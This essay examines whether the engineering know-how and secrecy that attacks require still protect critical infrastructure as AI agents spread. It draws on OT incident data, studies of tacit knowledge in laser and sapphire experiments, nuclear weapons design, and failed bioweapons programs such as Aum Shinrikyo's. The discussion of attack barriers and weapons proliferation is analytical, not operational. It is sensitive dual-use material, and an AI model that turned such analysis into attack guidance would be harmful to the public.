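# How far know-how and secrecy protect critical infrastructure from AI agents

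## The kinds of knowledge an attack on infrastructure requires

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, water, fuel and transport. Computers run most of it. Engineers call the computers and controllers that run physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the office IT that handles mail and invoices. A controller, often called a PLC, is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves or switches. Operators watch the readings on screens and step in when something looks wrong.

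Many of these systems have weak defenses. Owners connect OT devices to the internet so that staff can monitor them remotely, which makes the devices attractive to hackers, according to the World Economic Forum's (2026) summary of an advisory from US agencies. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026), from the industrial security team of a Russian antivirus company, describes water utilities as typically small private enterprises that struggle to pay for security. It also says that US states and water associations went to court in 2023 and blocked a federal requirement for cybersecurity audits.

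Many attackers are willing to target infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water-sector systems in July 2026, with reports from at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Minnesota officials put the number of water systems in their state at over 30, according to McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026).

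Even so, cyberattacks on infrastructure have caused very little physical damage. CISA said that none of the July attacks caused significant disruption, although WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) mentions boil-water notices and utilities that had to run their plants by hand for some time. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) lists 57 publicly known cyberattacks with physical consequences in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. It counts even a delay in production as a physical consequence, and only seven of the 57 attacks hit oil and gas, water, electric power, or metals and mining. One of the report's two publishers sells industrial security equipment and has no obvious reason to understate the danger. Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, reviewed the same data and called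 the numbers very small and largely unchanged since 2022.

A popular explanation is that serious damage takes knowledge most attackers lack. "Wanting to destroy a plant is common," according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, but learning how takes years in an industry. If that is right, AI could make serious attacks much easier, because AI models are very good at supplying some kinds of knowledge. They may be poor at supplying others, so the effect depends on which kind attackers have lacked.

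Producing a chosen physical effect takes more than getting into a network. An intruder who reaches a controller can usually change something, but the result depends on the plant. If a pump stops, a tank may run dry, a second pump may take over, or an operator may step in manually. Help Net Security argues that sending instructions to a controller has been easy for years, but that the engineering knowledge to predict how the machine will respond is scarce. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) likewise found many modern attempts on industrial machinery "either timid, lazy, or clumsy", and singled out an attack on refrigeration at an Israeli food plant for the understanding behind it.

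### Knowledge that people cannot state, and knowledge they withhold

The idea that some knowledge is hard to write down comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that he knew how to ride a bicycle and swim but could not tell how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. He wrote his best-known line, "we can know more than we can tell", in a later book, *The Tacit Dimension*, and the introductory essay *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* presents it as the starting point of his account.

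Polanyi's phrase covers several different obstacles. The sociologist Harry Collins, who came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, divides them into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010).

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could describe but has not. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, calls it "tacit for no deep reason". The person may be keeping it secret, or may not realize what the other person needs to hear. For example, a host who has lived with a sticking bathroom door for ten years forgets to warn a guest about it.

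Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that a person has but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people absorb it by living among others who have it. Examples include the rules of a spoken language and knowing how to ride a bicycle through traffic, where the rider has to judge what a driver's hesitation at a junction means in that particular town.

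Collins thinks people could in principle explain the relational and somatic kinds. He regards the collective kind as beyond explanation "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some genius might prove him wrong tomorrow. Henry, a physician who reviews the book in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, takes the distinction between what can be explained and what must remain tacit to be the book's main concern. The distinction does not divide occupations neatly, because Collins insists that the three kinds usually occur together. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but judging how far a loaf can fall short and still be acceptable requires collective knowledge.

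His scheme classes a kept secret as tacit knowledge because a person who wants a secret, like one who wants a skill, has to deal with whoever holds it. That makes sense for a sociologist of science, but for a power station's defenders the most important difference between the two is how they get lost. A secret is already in words or could be, so a thief, a leaker or a carelessly published web page can give all of it away, while a skill can't be handed over that way.

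The term *tacit knowledge* is therefore best reserved for skill or judgment that its holder cannot fully put into words and that people usually learn by practice or from one another. *Explicit knowledge* is knowledge that someone has written down or could write down, as in manuals, drawings and code. *Secret knowledge* is explicit knowledge kept from others by law or by its owner. It is classified if a state withholds it and proprietary if a company does.

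Two more terms describe what the knowledge is about, whatever form it takes. *Process knowledge* is an understanding of how a physical process, such as water treatment or refrigeration, behaves and fails. Much of it is in textbooks and university courses. *Site knowledge* is knowledge of one plant's own layout, settings, modifications and working habits. Some of it is recorded in drawings, which may be out of date, and some is known only to the people on shift.

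Looking after an old boiler in a school basement requires all of this knowledge. Any caretaker can read in the manual how to start it. The manufacturer keeps the burner's control program secret, so the school has to call the manufacturer's technician if the program has a fault. A heating engineer from another city would bring process knowledge, such as why pressure rises as the water warms and what scale does to pipes over the years. She would not know that one gauge has read high since 2009 or that somebody once moved a shut-off valve behind the old coal store. The caretaker knows both, but he doesn't mention the gauge because he no longer notices it. He can also tell from the sound of the burner that it needs cleaning, though he could not describe what he hears. He learned by working in schools how cold a classroom may get before it is worth disturbing the head teacher. If the same boiler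 were under a military command post, the pipe drawings would also be classified.

The example also shows why "know-how" is an imprecise explanation. The refrigeration engineering that Help Net Security calls scarce is mostly explicit knowledge that people teach and publish. On this account, attackers have lacked it because of the time it takes to learn, which is a different barrier from skill or secrecy.

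### Nuisance, interruption and damage

How much an attacker must know depends on what the attacker wants. Nuisance attacks require the least knowledge. An attacker with access and ordinary computer skills can put a slogan on an operator's screen, falsify a reading or change a password. Kaspersky ICS CERT notes that when intruders altered the fuel levels shown on gauges at US gas stations, officials reported no physical damage.

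Interrupting service is a bigger goal, but it often takes no more understanding of the machinery. Ginter and colleagues describe four ways in which cyberattacks have stopped physical operations. Attackers may impair the OT itself, or they may disable an office system that production depends on. The owner may shut down a healthy plant as a precaution. Or a supplier or customer may stop, forcing the plant to stop too. Historically, the first three each accounted for roughly 30 percent of cases and the last for 10 percent, so about 70 percent of stoppages happened without anyone interfering with the controls. (The 2025 reports gave too little information to update those shares.) Most of the attacks counted are ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. An apparent ransomware attack, which required no knowledge of how to build cars, closed the carmaker Jaguar Land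 Rover's British factories for over a month and cost the UK economy an estimated $2.5 billion.

Process knowledge and site knowledge start to matter when an attacker wants to cause lasting physical damage, meaning wrecked equipment, a spill, or injured people. The attacker has to foresee how the process will respond and what the plant's protections and staff will do about it. Simple processes require less of this knowledge, so attacking a sluice gate presumably takes less than attacking a refinery. In 2025 hacktivists (politically motivated amateurs) opened floodgates at a Norwegian dam, in what Ginter and colleagues call an apparently "low tech" attack. Kaspersky ICS CERT also recalls a recent incident in Køge, Denmark, that ruptured a main pipeline.

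Some attacks fall between interruption and damage. Attackers whom Ginter and colleagues identify as Russian broke into more than 30 small Polish wind and solar sites in December 2025 and erased the software inside an undisclosed number of control devices. Power kept flowing, but some of the devices were probably beyond repair. This damage was to computers, which attackers can erase without understanding turbines.

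### What AI could supply

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out many steps with software tools and little human direction. Researchers who study how much AI helps people do dangerous things use the term *uplift* for how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had. A chatbot that correctly explains a controller's manual gives little uplift to someone who would have understood the manual anyway, but a good deal to someone who would have given up on it.

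Claims that AI has lowered the barrier have so far mostly concerned explicit knowledge. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, quotes security specialists who think AI cuts the time and expertise needed to understand specialized equipment. One of them said that attackers might previously have had to obtain the devices or pore over technical manuals. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts in a campaign against industrial controllers, as WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) reports. Neither account shows AI supplying skill like the caretaker's or unpublished facts about a particular plant. Kaspersky ICS CERT forecasts that AI tools will soon close the gap between today's mass attackers and the specialists of the past, but the one AI-assisted attempt to reach OT that it describes failed.

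Uplift is harder to apply to agents because it measures how much AI helps people. If an agent does the work itself, the person using it may never need to learn anything, and a trial that compares people with and without a chatbot would not measure that.

### What would show that knowledge protects

The rarity of damaging attacks is, by itself, very weak evidence that the need for know-how protects infrastructure. Better evidence comes from attempts in which the attackers had access and wanted to do damage but failed because they lacked the know-how. This excludes attempts that never got past the office network and those in which the attackers knew exactly what to do but a safety device stopped them. If attackers who understood the process did harm and others with the same access did none, knowledge is a plausible explanation for the difference. Serious damage by people who knew next to nothing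 would be evidence against this protection.

Such cases are hard to interpret even when the facts are public. In 2026 researchers described sabotage software aimed at Israeli water plants that was not fit for use. Kaspersky ICS CERT attributes this to the developers' probable carelessness and immaturity, while Help Net Security attributes it to their ignorance of the machinery. Both explanations could be true. Lists of incidents could also understate how much protection the need for know-how provides, because a group that knows it lacks the skill may never attempt an attack.

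A lack of knowledge may also delay attackers rather than stop them. In 2023, an Iran-linked group displayed slogans on operators' screens. It has since moved on to rewriting the logic of controllers, after spending 18 months building the tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), which reports research by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Anything that shortens those 18 months to a few weeks would weaken this protection, though attackers would still need the knowledge.

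Lack of motive is a rival explanation for why destructive attacks are rare, and it accounts for much of the record. Ransomware gangs want payment, and destroying a compressor earns them nothing extra. The attackers who deliberately seek physical effects are states and hacktivists, and Ginter and colleagues attribute only 14 of the 57 attacks in 2025 to them. Peterson breaks the 14 down into 11 by hacktivists and three by states.

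Deterrence could explain much of states' restraint, since they risk retaliation. They may also be saving their more expensive attack tools. Ginter and colleagues point out that such a tool loses its value once defenders have seen it, so a state will use the cheapest one that works, and its past attacks are a poor guide to its abilities. The summer of 2026 offers some evidence that motive and deterrence are not the full explanation. The United States and Iran were at war, and US agencies had already named Iranian-affiliated attackers in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), yet Sabin found only limited disruption. But countries at war also hold back, and the attackers may have wanted only to cause a boil-water notice.

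Safety equipment and alert staff may also explain why some attacks fail to cause harm. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes two examples. In 2025, a group that Swedish authorities link to Russia tried to disrupt a thermal power plant, and the minister for civil defense credited the plant's built-in protection for stopping the attack. When ransomware hit the water works of Minot, North Dakota, operators ran the plant manually for about 16 hours and the water stayed safe. This explanation is hard to separate from the attackers' lack of knowledge, since a better-informed attacker might have allowed for the protection. It isn't publicly known whether the attackers in Sweden knew the protection was there.

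Finally, the record of incidents may be wrong. Hemsley and Fisher's *History of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents* (2018), a study from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, states that most malicious activity against industrial control systems is never made public, and Ginter and colleagues say their own count is certainly too low. A wrecked plant is harder to hide than a break-in, so missing reports probably do more to explain why few intrusions are known than why few destructive attacks are. An owner can still attribute a wrecked machine to ordinary failure, either by mistake or to conceal an attack. Some incidents are also wrongly blamed on hackers. Hemsley and Fisher include the 2008 explosion of a Turkish oil pipeline, which many reports attributed to hackers, to explain that the cause was a physical attack.

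## Lasers and nuclear weapons: what written instructions left out

The best-known evidence that written instructions can fail comes from laboratories that tried to copy a laser. Early in 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, which it had first built in secret two years earlier. It was a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had managed much more than half that. The device was neither large nor very expensive, and someone who had already built one could assemble the simple version in a few days. Physicists in Britain soon wanted their own.

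*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser. In the summer of 1971, Collins interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He later held interviews at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and there was plenty to read. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits and telephone calls or a transfer of staff. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

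Scientists deliberately left some information out of their papers. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". British scientists who felt they were competing let visitors look around and answered their questions, but volunteered no information.

Other gaps arose because nobody knew what mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* with him, Collins describes the laser's circuit diagram, which shows a wire running from a heavy component to an electrode. A reader would naturally stand the component on the bench, which makes the wire too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have seen a metal frame holding the component close to the electrode. People also assumed that unimportant details mattered. One laboratory failed to machine its electrodes to the exact curves that the source laboratory's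 equations seemed to demand. Another had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that better cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

Most of what the copiers lacked was explicit knowledge that its holders had kept back or had not thought to mention. Little of it was tacit in the strict sense, since "keep the wire short" and "the curves needn't be exact" are easy to write down once someone has noticed that they matter.

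Collins acknowledged limits to his result. He allowed that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading anything, and a British and a French group had in fact built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians. One later article included scale drawings and part numbers, and was detailed enough that an American group was trying to build from it, though the group began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins also said his example was probably "untypically suitable" for his argument, since the field was new and the work experimental.

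### Twenty years of low readings

The result in Collins's second case took much longer to repeat. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals, once set ringing, vibrate for an extraordinarily long time. They reported quality factors, or Q, of up to 400 million, where a higher Q means the vibration decays more slowly. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the measurement because sapphire looked like the best material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Before the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million.

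*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the Glasgow group finally measured a high Q. In 1998 its members spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Russian left a crystal behind, and the group spent three weeks hanging it in 20 different ways without success. He then told them he had checked his notebooks and that crystal was not so good after all. They carried on because they had watched him work and trusted him. He came back in 1999, and after another week of work they measured a Q above 100 million. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

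The Russian visitor passed on some manual skills. The crystal hangs in a loop of fine thread, which needs a little grease. A book by the Moscow group recommended pork fat, but the right amount can't be put into words, and one of the Glasgow experimenters judged it by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, which worked for some of the Glasgow physicists but not for others, whose skin was too dry. He also had better habits, such as doing trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time. But the leader of the Glasgow group thought the main lesson was patience. His team would have accepted a low figure after getting it several times in a morning, whereas the visitor would go on making tiny changes for days.

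Collins attributes the 20-year gap only partly to a lack of tacit knowledge. The Cold War had kept the two communities apart, some Western scientists doubted the Russian results, and others suspected that the Moscow group had special crystals. In July 1999 an Australian group mentioned that it had repeated the measurement independently. As a partial remedy, Collins proposed that experimenters publish how many attempts a result took at first and how many it still takes. If that would help, some of what Glasgow learned from its visitor could have been published from the start.

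### Judgment in weapons design

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied Collins's idea to the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. They agreed that the physics in textbooks would survive almost anything, but argued that design also depends on judgment that designers pass to one another at work. If design and testing stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, that judgment could be lost as the designers died, and anyone who wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent part of the craft.

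Much of their evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. MacKenzie describes these at length in *Knowing Machines*. The two interviewers had no security clearance and asked only about unclassified matters. Designers told them that even the best computer programs, some of them a million lines long, only approximate an explosion, so somebody has to judge which results to believe. A new designer with the right physics background took five years to become useful and might take ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, and another counted about seventy.

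Production also required judgment. Parts inevitably picked up small scratches, and the factories reported the damage to the designers, who decided whether it mattered. At Livermore, one of the two US design laboratories, designers handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each weapon system.

Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to emphasize the importance of their own judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. That is a reasonable answer, although people in most trades probably think their work is harder to write down than it is.

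The history of weapons programs supports the argument less clearly. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would later direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. After the war Britain took five years to copy the American bomb, longer than the original project, even with the help of scientists who had been at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union took four years to build its own with the help of a stolen description.

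MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against treating those durations as good evidence that documents were not enough. Each program had to produce its own nuclear material as well as a design, and nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Britain also had fewer resources. The missing knowledge might have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering that physicists had never studied, though MacKenzie and Spinardi doubt it. The first test by every country after the United States seems to have worked, which they accept as evidence against a strong version of their view. The early failures they describe were American. Livermore had full access to Los Alamos's documents, but its first two tests failed in 1953, partly because it had decided not to copy the older laboratory's designs.

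Iraq's nuclear weapons program was a test of whether a country could make up for missing know-how with purchases. From the mid-1970s, Iraq collected the open literature, obtained useful computer programs and bought much specialized equipment from Western companies. It still had no weapon by 1991, and MacKenzie and Spinardi quote one assessment that attributes this to a "lack of skilled personnel". But Israel had also wrecked the reactor Iraq may have been counting on in a 1981 air raid, which left Iraq with a harder route to nuclear material.

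The United States had already stopped nuclear testing when MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, so part of their prediction can be checked against what has happened since. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* reports that in 2005 Linton Brooks, then head of the agency that maintains US warheads, said everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit on one bus. The laboratories responded by training successors, using new experiments and some of the world's most powerful computers, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. Even so, their senior managers say that confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgment. That reliance on judgment fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, but the training shows that an owner who sees the loss of know-how coming can do something about it.

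### Fogbank

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Brooks led, did lose the know-how to make one material, code-named Fogbank. The material is used in the W76, a warhead carried on US Navy submarines, and the NNSA had to relearn how to make it when it began refurbishing the warheads. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008 and that the NNSA spent $69 million on Fogbank's production problems.

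Many people cite this story as proof that Cold War skills are dying out. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, objects that GAO's auditors described bad management and did not find a shortage of expertise. GAO did report that the NNSA had a plan to reduce this very risk and failed to carry it out. The two readings can both be true, since the agency would hardly have needed a plan if making Fogbank had been routine, and a better-run program might have relearned the process for less money.

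We can't tell from the dates and costs what kind of knowledge was lost. Workers may have had a feel for the process they could never have described, or the plant may have kept poor records. Either way, the owner, with a large budget and a legal right to every surviving document, got the material back about a year late.

### A bomb on paper

An earlier American experiment seems to point the other way. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, the forerunner of Livermore, set young physicists to designing a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources, to find out how easily one more country, the "Nth", could join the nuclear powers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) names three participants, all with new doctorates and little or no experience of nuclear physics.

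The participants finished in April 1967. The National Security Archive, which obtains and publishes declassified government records, reports that they produced a design for a "credible nuclear weapon". The participants said in later press interviews that the device would have had about the force of the Hiroshima bomb if built and tested.

The experiment tested whether capable newcomers could use library sources to produce a plausible design. It left out obtaining the nuclear material, making the parts and finding out whether the weapon worked, which were the stages where the laser builders and the wartime engineers had run into trouble. Even the design result is hard for outsiders to check, because the government released the summary report with large parts blacked out, as the National Security Archive notes.

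The physicists also had advantages that don't appear in a list of their sources. A doctorate in physics is a kind of apprenticeship, in which students pick up a sense of which approximations are safe. The physicists knew, too, that the bomb was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi consider this knowledge a real help to later programs, because people who know a task can be done are less likely to take early failures as a sign that it can't.

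Still, the experiment counts against any claim that new designers must learn from existing ones. It conflicts less with the interviews than it first seems to, because the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had mostly worked on highly refined weapons, where small errors can ruin the result. They concede that the need for judgment in simpler designs is more open to dispute.

### A barrier or a delay

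A lack of tacit knowledge is a barrier if people without it can't succeed however long they try, and a delay if they can work the skill out for themselves by spending time and money. The studies are mostly evidence of delay, since Glasgow made its measurement, the British built their bomb, and the NNSA produced its Fogbank. The skill may well have been indispensable, because somebody had to acquire it in each case, but the Australian sapphire group and the French laser builders show that people could sometimes acquire it without a teacher.

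MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that the need for tacit knowledge slows weapons development, as friction would. In a newspaper article from the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that nothing in their research ruled out someone building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts. Specialists disagree about that. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that once the makers of a crude weapon had the nuclear material, they needed only readily available knowledge and equipment. But he later co-wrote an analysis that gave more weight to the skills they would lack.

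Other writers treat skill as one requirement among many. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, asks how essential it is and opens with a list of what a nuclear state needs, including nuclear material, money and institutions able to manage a very large project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials, its institutions and the meaning people attach to the weapons. On this view, it is hard to tell how much a lack of skill contributed to any program's failure, because failed programs usually lacked several things at once.

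A delay can still protect, because some people give up before they succeed. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't make it run, and gave up. The Glasgow group might also have given up if its members had not trusted their visitor. Studies of know-how probably understate the obstacle because they miss many people who gave up early, just as lists of cyberattacks miss groups that never tried.

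A delay also helps if someone notices the attempt while it is under way. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that inspectors and intelligence agencies would catch a country trying to rebuild a nuclear arsenal, especially if it had to make the nuclear material again. Defenders of a waterworks can't rely on that, because preparing a cyberattack doesn't require a large factory that others could detect.

How long the delay lasts depends on the state of the field. Collins describes skills becoming routine as scientists understand them better, share them more widely or build them into a machine that anyone can switch on. This had begun to happen with the TEA laser by 1974, when a British laboratory that had failed to build the laser bought one from a manufacturer. A skill that held a laboratory up for years can therefore stop mattering even if the laboratory never learns it.

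A missing skill might delay one attacker by a few months and stop another altogether, depending partly on whether they can see their mistakes. People building a laser could tell whether it worked, and the Glasgow physicists got a number after every run. Weapons designers valued nuclear tests because they gave the same kind of feedback. An attacker rarely gets repeated attempts at damaging a plant, and each attempt on the real equipment risks alerting the staff.

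## Bioweapons programs that had money and documents and still failed

Secret biological weapons programs were a harder test of know-how than lasers were, because the people in them couldn't telephone another laboratory for advice. Biological weapons spread living microbes, such as anthrax bacteria, or the poisons that microbes make. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the Soviet Union and Iraq all had money and scientists but got much less than they paid for, even though much of the underlying science is in print and universities and drug companies use much of the same equipment.

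### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled some two dozen properties, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, ran for parliament in 1990 along with his senior followers. They lost badly, and he began trying to hasten the apocalypse he had been predicting. The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

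*オウム真理教* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the Japanese second edition of a study first published in 2011, gives the fullest account of those weapons. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed imprisoned leaders of the cult, some of them awaiting execution. Prison rules limited each interview to an hour and banned recording. The team thought most of its informants were candid. But the man who had run the biological program did not talk to them, so the account of its failure comes mainly from his colleagues.

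The head of the cult's biological program had a degree from an agricultural and veterinary university and had studied viruses as a graduate student. Other leaders involved in the weapons work included a physician, a physicist and a chemist with a master's degree. But Bleek believes the program's head lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria, which both of the cult's main biological projects required.

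The cult attempted at least nine biological attacks, and all of them failed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*, which cites a New York Times investigation. Nobody appears to have been hurt. But the cult's chemical attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, together killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

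That contrast is the most useful evidence in the case. Both programs had the same leader, funding and need for secrecy, and faced the same police, yet only the chemical program killed anyone. The chemist worked in the field he had trained in, while the head of the biological program worked in a field neighboring his own. Danzig said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow written instructions. But his team calls the reasons for the gap complex, and the two programs also needed different materials and equipment.

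Secrecy hurt both programs. Danzig and colleagues found that a small group of senior leaders did most of the work themselves, which made the secret easy to keep but sharply limited the skills they could draw on. The people with authority and money were badly placed to judge technical questions. According to CNAS, leaders also exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara. In autumn 1990, police arrested three of the leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its biological and chemical facilities. According to Bleek, the biological work resumed in 1992.

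### The Soviet Union and Iraq

The Soviet Union had the time, experts and state protection that Aum lacked. For nearly two decades it violated the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, using five military facilities and a network of nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Its earlier program had begun about 20 years before the American one.

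The Soviet program did produce weapons. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of expert reviews of a book on these programs, cite a defector's claim that the Soviet Union made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. But by the 1960s it was no further ahead than the United States, despite its early start. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how it then started a much larger program based on the new techniques of genetic engineering. After two decades of enormous spending, that program had not produced a weapon based on an engineered microbe.

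A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive written procedures to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of further testing. The resulting weapon differed from the original. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes this case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. The Stepnogorsk staff had every document they could legitimately want and a government that wanted them to succeed, so neither withheld documents nor a lack of money explains the delay.

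Scientists who were already experts also had to learn the specialized skills of weapons work. The Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* describes a Soviet institute that opened in the 1970s with leading virologists on its staff. They took about five years to learn these skills, even with experienced weapons scientists teaching them. Veterans of the American program, who had nobody to learn from when they started, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades.

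The defectors and scientists who have talked about the Soviet program described only the part that posed as civilian. According to an earlier article by Zilinskas, the larger part belonged to the Ministry of Defense, which kept it strictly secret. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether military laboratories had the same troubles or were better run.

Iraq's main effort was smaller and much shorter, running from the mid-1980s to the Gulf War of 1991. It started with a reasonably strong base of scientists, but the regime wanted loyal members of the ruling party and soon removed many of the professionals. Some of its specialists were in the wrong fields, including a cancer expert whose training was of little help with the microbes the program had chosen. In 1995 Iraq admitted to United Nations inspectors that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley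 still maintains that Iraq never had a working weapon, which she defines as one that can cause mass casualties when used. A filled warhead doesn't meet that demanding standard if its contents would not survive delivery.

### How secrecy keeps people from learning

In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) compares these three programs with those of the United States and South Africa. She and a colleague had interviewed former weapons scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet programs. She concludes that getting the microbes, equipment and papers to make a biological weapon is easier than building up the knowledge to use them.

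Much of that knowledge belongs to groups. An individual scientist has personal skills, some of them unconscious. A team that has worked together for years also has what she calls communal knowledge, which is more than the sum of what its members know, and no one member has all of it. If the team breaks up, the members keep their own skills, but the communal knowledge tends to disappear. Aum lost a little of this knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

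Know-how is very hard to build in a program that has to stay hidden. Managers divide the work and tell people as little as possible about the rest of it, so a scientist who is stuck may not know that a colleague in another building has already solved the problem. In the Soviet program, a few capable directors made progress, but the divisions between institutes kept their improvements from spreading.

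Managers of covert programs also tend to choose people they trust over people who are competent. At one point a dentist ran a facility in South Africa's program because he was loyal to its director. An incompetent manager has a reason to make his unit even more secretive, since secrecy hides his failures from his superiors. Fear also discourages people from reporting failed experiments, which makes it hard to learn from them. Soviet scientists sometimes faked results, and Iraqi scientists worked under the threat of violence.

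The measures that hide a program from its enemies also keep its own members from learning what they need to know. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore thinks inspections would be worthwhile even if they never caught anyone, because a program that expects a visit may stop work, move its equipment or destroy its records. Aum's reaction to the land-fraud arrests fits her argument.

Secrecy doesn't always have this effect. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret. Alexander Montgomery, one of the reviewers in Eden and colleagues, credits Robert Oppenheimer with keeping bureaucracy at Los Alamos to a minimum and encouraging exchange between different parts of the project. A government that can gather its scientists in one guarded town can let them talk freely to one another while keeping their work secret from outsiders. A cult that fears the local police can't do that, and a state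 that is hiding a program from treaty partners, or distrusts its own scientists, may choose not to.

### Analysts who counted documents and equipment

Many experts expected biological weapons to spread quickly, which is odd if these programs were so difficult. After the subway attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). In 2008 a US commission predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) admits that he gave similar lectures many times, although he added that an attacker would need a lot of tacit knowledge.

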